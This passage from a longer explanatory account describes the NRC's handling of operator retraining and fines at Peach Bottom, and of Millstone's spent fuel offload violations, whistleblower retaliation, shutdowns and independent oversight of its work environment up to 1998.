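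The NRC tested the crews again in August and September 1988, on Peach Bottom's own new simulator, and this time it found weaknesses. Some crews had trouble with the procedures for responding to sudden changes in the plant, with routine equipment tests and with the emergency plan. The company promised more training, and the NRC said it would need the results of another assessment before deciding whether the plant was ready.

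The simulator was a good test of whether a crew could work together in an emergency. But the operators knew that examiners were watching, and the exercise gave them enough to do to stay awake. No exercise could reproduce a quiet night shift, so the NRC said it would keep monitoring the plant for some time to see whether the training had worked.

### Why the operators kept their licences

The NRC waited until the operators had finished retraining before it decided what to do about them. Between February and May 1988 it met individually with the operators who had worked shifts at or shortly before the shutdown, and seriously considered revoking licences. The shift superintendents already no longer held licences because the company had removed them from licensed duties. One operator had resigned, and two others chose not to return to licensed work.

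The NRC let the rest of the operators keep their licences. Its staff thought the retraining had worked, and each operator had admitted to some form of inattention. Most had also accepted personal responsibility when they could have blamed their managers. The staff still thought the managers bore much of the responsibility, because the climate under them had let the habit spread. The operators also knew the plant well, and the staff argued that it was safer to keep some of that experience than to lose it all.

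A shortage of operators supported this last argument. By October 1988 the company had 25 reactor operators, but 11 held licences only for shutdown and refuelling. The remaining 14 were enough to run one reactor, so running both would have to wait. If the NRC had revoked the experienced operators' licences, newcomers would have had to restart a plant idle for more than a year. The shortage does not prove that the retraining had worked, but it made giving the experienced operators a second chance easier to defend.

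On August 9, 1988, the NRC sent enforcement letters to 36 current and former employees and fined 33 operators between $500 and $1,000 each. It spared the newest operators but included people who had left, partly to deter others. The next day it proposed fining the company $1.25 million, a record at the time.

The shutdown had already cost the company far more than the fine. The company reported $58 million in shutdown costs for 1987, covering only the first nine months of the shutdown, and Three Mile Island Alert reports that earnings fell from $2.60 a share in 1986 to $2.33. The NRC acknowledged that these losses should already have been a clear warning to the industry. It added the fine because it considered headquarters' failure to know about the conduct and correct it the primary cause of the shutdown, and because it wanted utilities to expect a penalty on top of the cost of repairs.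 The fine was only about 2 percent of the 1987 shutdown costs and can have added little to the deterrent, but it formally recorded the NRC's judgement of the company's headquarters.

### What the public and Pennsylvania could contest

The NRC took comments on the revised plan at three public meetings near the plant in May 1988. Some speakers trusted the new managers and wanted the plant restarted for its jobs and taxes. Others asked about drug use, evacuation plans and the strength of the reactors' containment. The NRC confirmed part of one complaint, that the plant's security guards had worked 60 to 70 hours a week. The company had since cut their overtime sharply, but in July 1988 inspectors still found problems with security staffing.

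One speaker in Maryland asked what assurance there was that management would not deteriorate again. The NRC grouped his question with other comments about management and, without answering him directly, replied by describing the plan's revisions and INPO's criticisms.

Pennsylvania wanted a formal hearing, where it could challenge the company's evidence. It could seek one because the company needed to amend its licences to reflect the new organization. In January 1988 the state petitioned to intervene and opposed a finding of no significant hazard, which would let the NRC approve the amendments before any hearing. The NRC issued them in June. Pennsylvania filed seven specific objections in August, but agreed with the company to postpone the formal response until November 7 while they tried to settle. The NRC accepted the restart plan on October 19, before any hearing took place.

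The state was in a difficult position because its petition concerned the amendment, not the larger question of whether the company had changed enough to run the plant. The NRC could answer that question through its own reviews and inspections, and it treated the public's views as comments to consider.

### A restart without written criteria

In May 1989 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), published *Nuclear Regulation*, which found the NRC's handling of the case reasonable but noted that the agency had no criteria for what it or a utility should do after a shutdown. A 1987 GAO report had found that the NRC also had no guidelines for utilities on when safety or management problems were severe enough for a shutdown. The NRC had therefore relied on its own judgement both to close Peach Bottom and to decide what restart required.

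The NRC worked out its procedure as it went along. A panel of staff from its regional office and headquarters reviewed the company's plan. The company assessed its own readiness, INPO was to evaluate the plant again, and NRC inspectors checked the results. The company also had to reduce a maintenance backlog that was larger than it had expected, and GAO found that it had made significant progress by March 1989. According to NRC minutes from August 1989, William Russell, who headed the NRC's regional office, told a meeting that such panels had been effective but took a lot of staff time.

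GAO recommended that the NRC adopt written criteria requiring at least an approved plan, inspections to confirm that the utility had carried it out, an independent review and public participation. The NRC issued guidelines that included all four in March 1990, so the model for later restarts came largely from the procedure improvised at Peach Bottom.

In the decisive inspection, in February 1989, an NRC team examined how far the company had carried out its plan. Russell reported that the team had found no fundamental flaws that would stop the company from protecting the public. Commissioner James Curtiss visited on March 27, and the notes of his visit are filed with Stello's enforcement paper. The inspectors he met saw no significant obstacle to a restart, though they expected attitudes to take longer to change. They also worried that the company might concentrate on its operators and neglect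 other programs.

Curtiss was concerned that four of the six shift managers were due to move to other jobs within six to ten months, barely enough time to return both reactors to service. The company had created the position to repair the link between operators and management, and most of the people in it would be leaving just as the crews returned to normal operation. The company replied that it was already training capable successors.

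The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to allow a restart. On April 26 Russell modified the order so that Unit 2 could run at up to 35 percent of full power. He wrote that the company had to show that its corrective actions worked "in an operating environment" before the NRC would release it from the order. The limit let inspectors watch the crews run the reactor at reduced power. Unit 3, where workers had been replacing pipes, returned to service late in 1989.

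## Millstone, to early 1996: retaliation against employees and the closing of three reactors

Employees at the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut, brought the NRC hundreds of safety complaints over a decade, whereas the agency learned about Peach Bottom's sleeping operators from one report by outsiders. The Millstone employees often went to the NRC after their managers had failed to act, and several lost their jobs. Northeast Utilities ran the plant's three reactors through a subsidiary. The complaint that finally drew national attention was about how the company refuelled Unit 1, the oldest reactor.

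### The dispute over Unit 1's spent fuel pool

When a company refuels a reactor, it usually replaces about a third of the fuel. The used fuel goes into the spent fuel pool, a deep tank of water that cools it and shields people from its radiation. Workers can either move just that third into the pool, or move all of the fuel there, service the empty reactor and then put the usable fuel back. The second method, called a full-core offload, puts much more heat into the pool. If the cooling system cannot remove the heat, the water warms and can eventually boil.

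The heat also depends on how long the fuel cools in the reactor before workers move it. Unit 1's Final Safety Analysis Report, the formal description of the plant and its safety calculations, covered two situations. In a normal refuelling, workers would move part of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In an "abnormal" or "emergency" case, they would move the whole core after 250 hours, and the pool would also need the shutdown cooling system, which normally cools the reactor.

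The NRC concluded in its *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) that in ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991, Unit 1's crews started full-core offloads before 250 hours had passed, and in seven of those, before 150 hours.

Unloading fuel early let the company restart the reactor sooner. *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*, Christianity Today's profile of the engineer who challenged the practice, mentions unloading only 65 hours after shutdown and puts the saving at two weeks of replacement power, at $500,000 a day. Two weeks seems too high, because the entire 250-hour wait is less than 11 days, but even four days would have saved $2 million.

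In most of these outages the fuel gave off more heat than the pool's heat exchangers were designed to remove, so crews also connected the shutdown cooling system. From 1980 to 1991 they did this without a written procedure. The NRC found that the two systems together always had enough capacity and that the water never exceeded its design limit of 150°F, but nobody had checked this in advance. A company may depart from its safety report without the NRC's permission only if it first shows in writing that the change raises no new safety question, and Northeast had not done so.

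Much of the public anger was about the company moving the whole core instead of a third of it. The NRC eventually decided that this broke no rule. It did not read the words "abnormal" and "emergency" as a promise that full-core offloads would be rare, although they might suggest that. The company had also told NRC staff about the practice at a meeting in June 1988, and the NRC encouraged plants to empty the core to reduce risk during a shutdown. The company's violations were starting offloads too early, failing to analyse the consequences and giving the NRC incomplete information.

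The company had two clear opportunities to correct that information. In June 1988, when it applied to store more fuel in the pool, it described the 150-hour and 250-hour cases without mentioning that its crews often started sooner. In October 1993 it reported to the NRC that full-core offloads might have overloaded the pool's cooling. It based the report on a hypothetical offload at 150 hours and left out the seven outages in which crews had started earlier. The following April the NRC treated the matter as a violation too minor to cite. The NRC later said it would have acted more severely if it had known the full extent of the practice.

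### George Galatis and the NRC

George Galatis, a senior engineer at Millstone, discovered the problem in 1992. He told his managers that the pool could boil and release radioactive steam, but they did not stop the practice. Galatis then told a colleague, George Betancourt, that they should contact the NRC. Betancourt agreed but warned Galatis that doing so would make him "dog meat".

Galatis held off for two years. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, his confidence fell further when someone left a valve open during a spring outage and spilled 12,000 gallons of reactor coolant. He persuaded his managers to set up a task force on whether the plant was safe to restart. By Galatis's account, its leader left for a golf vacation a few weeks before the planned startup. Galatis concluded that the effort was not serious and called Ernest Hadley, a lawyer who had represented other Millstone employees.

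In April 1994, Galatis himself reported the early offloads to the NRC, which let them pass without a citation that same month. After waiting for months, he filed his complaint again in a letter that described 16 problems, including the company's culture and pipes that he believed could not withstand an earthquake.

Galatis told two managers that he was going to the NRC. He said the company then downgraded his performance evaluation and sent his personnel file to its lawyers, and that one of the managers, DeBarba, "offered" to move him out of the nuclear group. Colleagues went silent when he entered a meeting. DeBarba told Time that he was unaware of any harassment. Galatis's account is detailed and resembles what other Millstone employees reported, but unlike some of the earlier cases, it remained an allegation.

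The dispute became public in 1995. In July the company asked the NRC to amend Unit 1's licence so that full-core offloads would be a normal part of refuelling. In August Galatis and We the People, a group that supported nuclear whistleblowers, petitioned the NRC to reject the application and shut down Unit 1. They accused the company of knowingly violating its licence for about 20 years and of obtaining earlier amendments with false statements.

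The NRC held a public meeting near the plant on November 8 and approved the amendment the next day. Taylor (1996), in *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*, explained that the staff had themselves assessed the equipment, procedures and heat calculations. They had refused to discuss the company's past conduct at the meeting because investigations were still under way.

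Galatis thought the NRC should have enforced the law before it granted the amendment. The NRC had reason to treat enforcement and the amendment separately, since a new procedure could be safe even if the company had broken the rules under the old one. But the NRC was approving a request from a company it was investigating for misleading it in earlier requests, and residents could easily conclude that the agency was legalizing the violation.

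Time put the story on its cover on March 4, 1996, and accused the NRC of routinely waiving safety rules so that plants could keep costs down. The article made the crisis famous, but by then the NRC's Inspector General had presented his findings on the offloads, the NRC had put Millstone on its watch list, and two of the three reactors were shut.

Galatis left later that year under a severance agreement. He had told Time he would not do it again. He believed his nuclear career was over, and he later entered a seminary.

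### The employees who came before him

In December 1995, the NRC's executive director ordered a review of how the company and the NRC had handled employees' concerns over the previous ten years. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), a body Connecticut had created to watch over its reactors, reprinted the resulting report. The reviewers noted that the NRC typically received ten or fewer allegations a year from a plant performing well. It received about 140 from Millstone in 1991 and about 30 in 1993, and the number rose slightly in both 1994 and 1995. The average was 42 a year, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996).

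The reviewers attributed the 1993 drop in allegations to the company's dismissal of two whistleblowers in 1991 and its later settlements with them, because these two people had made most of the allegations. A regulator that judged the plant by the number of complaints would have mistaken the drop for an improvement. The 1992 complaints were often justified, and the NRC substantiated more than 50 Millstone allegations that year.

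The reviewers studied nine employees' cases in depth and withheld their names, although eight had already received media attention. Two of the cases closely match those of Paul Blanch, an engineer, and Donald Del Core, an instrument technician.

| Employee | What the employee reported | Findings on retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, probably Blanch | Oil leaks in safety instruments | The NRC confirmed it and fined the company $100,000 in 1993 |
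| Engineer | An emergency cooling system that did not meet requirements | The NRC confirmed it and imposed fines totalling $220,000 in 1994, partly for delay in dealing with the system |
| Contractor's employee | Irregular radiation surveys and discharges, and sexual harassment of his wife | A Labor Department judge found in his favour, and the NRC proposed a $100,000 fine in June 1996; the company appealed the judge's decision |
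| Technician, probably Del Core | A defective radiation monitor, and eventually more than 500 other concerns | The Labor Department initially upheld 2 of his 12 complaints, and NRC investigators also found retaliation; he settled |
| Employee dismissed in 1991 | Breaches of overtime and maintenance rules | The Labor Department initially found retaliation, but NRC investigators decided that his dismissal was not retaliatory |
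| Employee who went to the NRC in 1988 | Co-workers who ignored safety procedures | The Labor Department initially agreed with him, but NRC offices disagreed with each other and took no action |
| Three others | Various technical problems and misconduct | No agency confirmed retaliation |

Most of these cases never reached a final ruling, and none of the findings came from a court. The NRC could fine a company for retaliation but could not give an employee back pay or a job. Employees had to seek those through the Labor Department, where an official investigated and either side could then demand a hearing before an administrative judge. Appeals were slow and expensive, so many employees settled. The man who had complained in 1988 won the first round and then withdrew, mainly because he could not afford a lawyer.

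The engineer, probably Blanch, had worked for the company since 1972. In early 1989 he became concerned about Rosemount transmitters, which measure conditions such as pressure and send the readings to other equipment. The transmitters could lose oil and fail when a safety system needed them. After he said at a meeting with the NRC that the problem could affect other plants, his supervisor criticized his conduct and told him he was off the project.

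The company hired a consultant, who praised the engineer's "unusual courage" and concluded that managers had harassed him. Although the company reprimanded his supervisor and manager, senior managers rejected this finding. That same September they ordered an audit of his group's use of contractors' time. The auditors found that two of his employees had submitted false time charges, so the audit had some basis, but the Labor Department initially found it discriminatory. The engineer settled and resigned in February 1993. The NRC issued its fine that May, and the company paid it in June while denying any violation.

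His technical concern proved important beyond Millstone. In 1990 the NRC sent reactor owners a bulletin about the transmitters, and in 1994 it cited Rosemount for failing to warn its customers adequately.

Del Core's complaints were mostly less serious. Christianity Today reports that he and another employee filed about 1,000, including some about faulty radiation monitors. After the company dismissed him in 1991, he applied for more than 250 jobs and never worked in the nuclear industry again. In the case that matches his, the NRC's reviewers said that the company should have resolved most of the concerns through ordinary work between departments. The NRC issued ten low-level violations based on his complaints and assigned five engineers full time to the backlog. So many complaints reached the NRC partly because the company's own system for correcting small problems did not work. The company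 said it dismissed him for being disruptive, and a manager could reasonably have found this many complaints disruptive.

Since 1991, Northeast's own internal studies had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns and did not fix the problems they reported. When the NRC sent the company a similar assessment in April 1992, the company replied that the weaknesses seemed to be mostly in the past. In January 1996, another internal team found that the program for handling employees' concerns had never been effective, because executives had not supported it and earlier recommendations had not led to coordinated action.

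That January the company also laid off 100 employees, who had to promise not to sue for harassment if they wanted severance pay. Four engineers told Time that they lost their jobs because they had given the NRC evidence supporting Blanch four years earlier. The company denied any connection.

### What the NRC had missed

The Inspector General investigates the NRC's own staff. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, summarized his findings on the fuel offloads in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman in November 1995. Staff in the regional office had known that Unit 1 was unloading its whole core but told the Inspector General they had not realized this conflicted with the normal refuelling described in the safety report. Staff at headquarters had missed opportunities to examine the practice. The Inspector General found no evidence that staff had conspired with the company to hide it. Jackson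 told Lieberman that the NRC should have paid attention sooner.

The company's staff had made much the same mistake. Nobody who worked on its applications to expand the pool had asked whether the refuelling described in them matched what crews were doing. The NRC did not find out either when it reviewed the applications, although both organizations had the necessary information.

The Inspector General also criticized the NRC for taking an "inordinate" time over the Rosemount transmitters. Most of the evidence about the NRC's handling of allegations comes from the ten-year review, led by John Hannon, an NRC manager. The reviewers found that NRC staff generally saw allegations as a burden and a distraction from more important work. They tended to take retaliation seriously only if the employee had also found a significant technical fault. In April 1989, for example, an NRC panel concluded that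 one complaint of discrimination had no safety significance.

The NRC made some basic mistakes in handling workers' concerns. In 1988 a doctor treating a contract worker for cancer wrote to the NRC on the worker's behalf about drug use and sloppy work at Millstone. Months later, NRC staff drafted a request for an investigation but never sent it. They passed the case to the FBI that October and closed it 14 months later without telling the worker. In 1991 they told him he had 30 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department about a 1987 dismissal. In other cases the NRC accidentally revealed employees' identities, or told employees who had lost faith in their managers to take their concerns back to those managers.

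Even when the NRC confirmed retaliation, it acted slowly. The case that was probably Blanch's took four years from the first complaint to the fine, and the emergency cooling case took nearly five. In the 1993 case, the NRC wrote that a vice president had taken part in the discrimination and that the chief executive had known of it but failed to correct it effectively. It still did not place the violation in its most serious category. The reviewers thought this sent an unclear message and made the NRC look lenient toward retaliation.

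Inspectors also struggled to judge whether employees were afraid to raise concerns. In December 1995 an NRC team that had interviewed 40 employees and 11 managers and supervisors reported significant progress and said most employees were comfortable raising concerns. The company's own team, working at about the same time, reached a much harsher conclusion. Hannon's group thought employees were unlikely to answer honestly when an NRC inspector asked directly about retaliation, and that inspectors generally lacked the skills to detect it.

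Northeast objected that Hannon's group had not interviewed a representative sample of employees. The reviewers replied that they were looking for the causes of known failures. Their cases show how retaliation happened and how the NRC responded, but not what share of the workforce was afraid. The company's own studies had found the same pattern, which makes the overall conclusion harder to dismiss.

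### Who shut the reactors

Northeast Utilities shut all three reactors without an order from the NRC. However, the NRC made restarting them progressively harder, and in June 1996 it took the restart decision away from the company.

| Reactor | When the company shut it | Reason for the shutdown | What the NRC then required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | November 1995 | Refuelling | A sworn account of how the company would follow its licence, safety report and NRC rules |
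| Unit 2 | February 20, 1996 | A possible design flaw that could block or reduce emergency cooling water | A similar account at least seven days before restart |
| Unit 3 | March 1996 | A problem with a containment isolation valve | Resolution of specified equipment and design problems before restart |

Unit 1 was down for refuelling. The NRC later told a local resident that the crew had finished moving the fuel to the pool on November 19. On December 13 the NRC demanded the sworn account. The company assigned 100 engineers to evaluate the plant, and they found more than 5,000 items to deal with before a restart, so the refuelling outage became an indefinite shutdown. By early 1996 the company expected Millstone to stay down until at least the end of June, at a cost of $75 million.

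Nuclear Engineering International attributes Unit 2's shutdown to the containment sump screens, which is consistent with an NRC letter that gives the date and reason for the shutdown. After a major leak, pumps can draw water from the floor of the containment building and send it back to cool the core. The screens keep out debris, but they can restrict the flow if they are poorly designed or clogged.

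Unit 3 was still running when Time published its story. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company shut it down later in March because of an isolation valve, which closes off a pipe where it passes through the containment wall. The NRC then told the company to resolve problems with the auxiliary feedwater valves and a system that sprays water inside the containment before restarting the reactor. Auxiliary feedwater helps remove heat from the reactor when the normal feedwater supply fails.

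*Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, an article in The Day by a journalist who had covered the crisis for the local newspaper, says that the NRC closed Unit 1 in November 1995 and the other two reactors in early 1996. The NRC's records contradict this. When it put Millstone on the watch list on January 29, 1996, it chose Category 2, which was for plants it still allowed to run. In 1999 it gave the company credit for having kept all three reactors shut for about two years and cited this as one reason not to fine it again, which would make little sense if the NRC had ordered the shutdowns.

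The newspaper's version is still understandable. Galatis had asked for a shutdown, the NRC was demanding answers under oath, and all three reactors were down within months. From June 1996, when the NRC moved Millstone to Category 3, the company also needed the Commission's vote to restart any of them. But the NRC only had to decide whether to let the company start up again, whereas at Peach Bottom it had to justify stopping a running reactor.

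### How the problems were connected

The fuel dispute spread to the other reactors because the company investigated why Unit 1's safety report was wrong. The NRC (1996) told other reactor owners that the company's team had found causes general enough for the same problems to exist at Units 2 and 3 and at Haddam Neck, another of its plants. On March 7 the NRC sent letters asking what the company was doing about these problems. NRC inspectors who examined Unit 3 that month and in May found that some of its operating, testing and maintenance practices also differed from its safety report, according to an NRC press release.

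An inaccurate safety report can hide a fault in the plant. Engineers use the report to decide whether a pump is large enough or whether a change is safe, so if it is out of date, their calculations may be correct only for the plant as it used to be. The NRC later found that engineering failures at Millstone, including failures to update the safety reports, had reduced safety margins for some equipment, at times for long periods. If managers also discouraged people from pointing out differences between the reports and the plant, the company lost one of its best ways of finding them.

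The most direct example is from 1989, when an engineer concluded that feedwater coolant injection, a system that supplies cooling water to the reactor in an emergency, was inoperable and that the company had to tell the NRC. His supervisor harassed him to influence that conclusion. The company turned him down for a vacant post and put off declaring the system inoperable from mid-June until November 17. The NRC's investigators found that the delay was deliberate, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

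In October 1996 the NRC applied the same reasoning to the whole site. Because people were now finding many faults at all three reactors, it inferred that some employees had been reluctant to report them earlier. This is plausible but not certain, since some employees may never have noticed the faults, particularly if they trusted the safety reports, and others had reported problems without result. The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council also blamed cost cutting by senior managers, which could have left faults uncorrected even if everyone had felt free to speak.

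However much each of these causes contributed, the company had to do more than repair equipment to make Millstone safe. It also had to find out where the plant differed from its documents, which required help from employees who had good reason to distrust the company.

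## Millstone, 1996 to 1999: outside checks on the plant and on the treatment of employees

The owner had begun the shutdown of Millstone's three reactors itself, but after the NRC moved them to Category 3 of its watch list in June 1996, restarting them required the commissioners' authorization. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) reviews what the NRC then required and the company's progress. Callan was the NRC's executive director, and his staff wrote papers advising the commissioners on the first restart.

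The June decision was not an order, but the company in effect consented to it on August 13, when it agreed in a letter not to take any reactor critical (start a self-sustaining chain reaction) until the Commission approved. The company had little reason to refuse, since the NRC could have ordered the reactors to stay shut.

### Checking the plant against its documents

The NRC issued the first of two orders the next day, August 14, 1996. This "confirmatory" order, a type that makes a company's own promises legally binding, took effect immediately. It required Northeast to hire outside engineers, subject to the NRC's approval, to check whether its repairs and reviews had worked. In its covering letter, the NRC noted that its inspectors and the company's auditors had been finding failures to control the plant's design since 1991. The NRC also conceded signs of weakness in its own oversight.

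The company was still finding discrepancies in the plant's design and documentation. On June 20 it reported 881 and proposed to correct 378 of them before restarting Unit 3. By July 2 it had found 1,187, of which 597 had to be corrected before the restart.

Unit 3 had looked like the soundest of the three reactors. On March 7, 1996, the NRC wrote that its inspections there had not revealed design faults like those at Units 1 and 2, but a special inspection then found such faults. Workers had left plastic shipping plugs in Rosemount transmitters, the make of instrument that Blanch had warned about. The company discovered that stress calculations for the pipes of an emergency spray system had not properly allowed for high temperatures. That error had existed for all ten years that the reactor had been running.

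*Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) describes the outside check, which began with the company comparing 88 systems important to safety or risk with their design documents. The company reported about 700,000 person-hours of work on this review, or roughly 350 years of full-time work for one person. The review led to 223 modifications of the plant, 491 changes to its safety report and 195 changes to procedures.

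The engineering firm Sargent & Lundy then spent about 160,000 hours testing the company's work. It reviewed 15 of the 88 systems in detail, along with their connections to 51 others. It also checked the most important design features of the 22 systems that would limit the harm from an accident. Finally, it examined 11 processes the company used to change things like drawings and instrument settings, because a sound process should keep the documents accurate in future.

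The company chose Sargent & Lundy, but NRC staff decided which systems the firm would review in detail and let the state's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council pick some of them. The company therefore could not steer the review toward its best work. Sargent & Lundy posted each discrepancy on a website two days after issuing it, and residents could read the company's replies there.

By May 21, 1998, the firm had found no discrepancy that would have stopped a safety system from working. It had found 18 cases in which the plant departed from its design or licence without losing a safety function, and 580 smaller errors, many of them in calculations. The NRC's inspectors, who spent about 12,000 hours on the project, raised the more worrying possibility that trapped air could disable pumps needed for emergency cooling. The company convinced them that it would not, but only after rechecking about 25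 systems.

Callan acknowledged that similar faults probably remained in systems that nobody outside the company had examined in full. He expected them to be minor, because the ones in the sample were. Ordinary sampling like this was possible because the engineers could compare the plant with a definite standard. If the safety report gave one flow rate and the pump delivered another, that was a discrepancy regardless of what anyone thought of the managers.

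### Managers on loan

Bruce Kenyon, the new president of Northeast's nuclear subsidiary, wanted managers from other utilities to lead the recovery. According to Nuclear Engineering International, PECO Energy was to lead the work on Unit 3 and Carolina Power & Light the work on Unit 1. Marty Bowling, a vice president at Virginia Power, headed the team for Unit 2. PECO, formerly the Philadelphia Electric Company, owned Peach Bottom, which the NRC had shut nine years earlier because of its management.

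Northeast's trustees gave Bowling the full authority of a company officer, so he could give orders as well as advice. Pate had wanted Philadelphia Electric to bring in enough outsiders to change its standards. Northeast went further and temporarily handed over whole parts of its management. Bowling blamed Millstone's problems on ineffective leadership, but he thought the new leaders also had to repair what the old ones had broken, including the system for correcting faults. The borrowed managers would eventually leave, however, and Northeast would then have to run the plant with its own people.

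### The order on employees

On October 24, 1996, the NRC (1996) published its review of how Millstone's owner and the NRC's own staff had treated employees' concerns. The reviewers, led by Hannon, named seven root causes at the company, including managers' reluctance to admit mistakes and a lack of accountability. They thought all seven reflected a failure of top leadership. Every problem they found had already been brought to the company's attention, often by its own studies.

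They also wrote that the vast majority of employees' complaints had little safety significance. Many involved potentially important problems with procedures or quality checks, and a few proved significant for safety. Someone at the company could fairly have asked why this record should keep three reactors shut.

The NRC issued its second order the same day. Frank Miraglia, the acting head of its reactor office, explained the reasoning in the *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). Nuclear plants depend on "defense in depth", which means several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to an accident. He argued that if employees remain reluctant to raise concerns, the whole workplace becomes less alert to safety, which "can affect safety". On this view, the reluctance matters even though most past complaints were minor, because a frightened employee may keep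 quiet about a serious fault as easily as a trivial one, leaving managers unaware that it needs correcting.

Miraglia was only setting conditions for restarting reactors that were already shut, so he did not need to identify an accident or a failed system that employees' silence had caused, and the order identified neither. He cited a May 1996 policy statement in which the NRC said it expected every company to maintain a safety-conscious work environment. The order made that expectation binding on one company, which had 20 days to request a hearing.

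Northeast had to write a plan for dealing with employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and hire an independent organization to oversee the plan. The NRC would approve the organization and its methods, and the overseers would have free access to the site. They had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every three months, so managers could not edit a report before the NRC saw it. The company had to answer every recommendation.

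The overseers were supposed to direct employees' safety concerns to existing channels. If an employee brought them a concern, they were to encourage the employee to take it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. They would pass it to the NRC themselves only if the employee refused to do either.

The oversight would last until the company had shown "by its performance" that it had corrected the conditions that led to the order. Miraglia expected to review the need for the oversight 12 to 24 months after the company put its plan into effect.

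### Little Harbor Consultants

The company proposed a small team of specialists, Little Harbor Consultants. Its leader had chaired a review of the troubled Comanche Peak plant in Texas. One member had coordinated an employee concerns program at another Texas plant, and a second was a wrongful dismissal lawyer. The NRC interviewed each member at length by telephone. It approved the team conditionally in April 1997 and gave final approval in August.

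Little Harbor was in an awkward position because its client, Northeast, was also the company it oversaw. Under the order, no one on the team could have been directly involved in the Millstone activities it would oversee. The NRC also made both companies certify under oath that Little Harbor and its members were financially independent of Northeast. The contract prohibited Little Harbor from working at any Northeast plant for 12 months after the order ended. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*, explained that this was meant to stop the consultants from writing flattering reports in the hope of more work.

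A task force of volunteer employees designed the company's plan, which eventually had more than 130 tasks. The company enlarged its employee concerns program from three or four full-time staff to about 25, most of them contractors. Interviewers recorded each concern and tried to settle it informally. If they could not, the staff classified and investigated it. A separate panel of employees monitored the program and reported directly to Kenyon.

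In May 1997, Little Harbor told the company that the plan did not cover everything in the order or say clearly how to measure success. In July it reported that the concerns program's staff were not following their own manual and resolved concerns inconsistently, and that some employees had lost confidence in the program's staff. By December it considered the program effective. Little Harbor made about 111 recommendations over ten months.

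### Grading a work environment

To decide whether Millstone could restart, the company adopted four tests:

- employees were willing to raise concerns
- managers dealt with those concerns effectively
- the employee concerns program resolved the ones that managers had not
- managers found and corrected places where the work environment was poor

Little Harbor had its own list of 12 attributes of a strong safety culture, which it divided among the four tests. It graded each attribute by colour, from red for a significant weakness, through three shades of yellow, to green for world class. The lowest grade good enough for a restart was plain yellow, one step above "yellow minus". The NRC had approved the list and the method, so the company could see in advance what it had to achieve, which Philadelphia Electric could not do in 1987. The grades still depended on the consultants' judgement.

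The outside reviewers relied mainly on interviews. They spoke to 239 people in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, choosing workers from every group and department. They asked whether people were willing to raise concerns, whether they trusted the company to handle them properly and whether questioning was normal at the plant. The 1997 interviews gave the reviewers a baseline for measuring change. They combined the answers with reviews of case files and investigations of particular incidents, which helped because frightened employees might not speak frankly to an interviewer either.

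In the company's own survey in November 1997, 1,756 employees and 841 contractors rated their leaders on a scale from 1 to 8. The average was 5.80, up from 4.71 in November 1996 and 5.70 in June 1997. Managers who scored below 4 had to work on an improvement plan. Nearly all of the gain came before the summer of 1997, when managers made some of their worst mistakes in the recovery, so the survey was a poor guide to what they would do under pressure.

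Another encouraging figure was that 88 percent of the people contacted about the employee concerns program said they would use it again. This was little evidence about employees who had been too afraid to use it at all.

Callan also compared the complaints that reached the NRC with those that reached the company:

| | 1996 | 1997 | January and February 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
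| Of these, substantiated by April 1998 | 14 | 10 | Not given |
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 | 47 |
| Of these, substantiated by April 1998 | 53 | 109 | Not given |

The NRC received more allegations from Millstone in 1997 than from any other nuclear site. Callan's staff did not consider this a failure, because the company had been urging employees to speak up and other recovering plants had also continued to produce many allegations. The staff were more impressed that employees were taking far more concerns to the company than to the NRC. Their reading is reasonable, since the number of concerns raised with the company doubled while the number of allegations hardly changed. More than half of the company's cases also proved justified, so employees were not merely using the program to air grievances.

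But in January 1999, nine months later, the same staff treated a low count as good news. Travers, who had succeeded Callan, cited a substantial fall in allegations as evidence that the improvement had lasted. Either reading may have been right at the time, but the number of allegations is weak evidence by itself if both a rise and a fall count in the company's favor.

The company also counted "focus areas", parts of the organization where the work environment was under strain. It had 33 in mid-1997 and nine by March 1998. The NRC staff noticed that the company had stopped listing groups where managers intervened early enough. The staff accepted this policy but warned that the count might no longer be a useful indicator.

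### New cases of possible retaliation

In July 1997, nine months after the order, the company disciplined current and former members of its training department. Some of the staff alleged discrimination, and the NRC was told that the episode was discouraging others from speaking up. That summer the company also took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. It later decided that it had treated them inappropriately, reversed the action and made amends.

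Little Harbor investigated both cases and published formal reports. It also looked into worsening relations in the group that checked the quality of work at the plant. While NRC evaluators were on site that winter, the company removed a maintenance manager, and his staff questioned the decision.

The company responded by setting up an Executive Review Board in the second half of 1997. Before a manager could reprimand, suspend, demote or dismiss anyone, the board had to consider whether the action might be retaliation, or might look like it to other employees. Its four members included the vice president of operations and the head of human resources. The board could stop a bad decision before it harmed the employee. Its creation also suggested that the company did not yet trust its supervisors to make such decisions alone.

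The NRC's staff generously took each episode as evidence that managers were now willing to admit mistakes and correct them promptly. This was a real change from 1989, when senior managers rejected their own consultant's finding that an engineer had been harassed. Even so, managers had mishandled these cases after the company had promised to do better and while Little Harbor and the NRC were watching, and it is hard to know what they would have done without that oversight.

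The program was also less developed than it looked on paper. Callan wrote that until the end of November 1997 the company had no proper organization for improving the work environment and left posts unfilled. Until October, the employees' panel had too few full-time members to do its job. The NRC also found that the consultants at Little Harbor had not yet reviewed the panel or formally tracked the company's answers to their recommendations, and that their first quarterly report lacked detail. The consultants corrected these faults over the following months.

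### The decision to restart Unit 3

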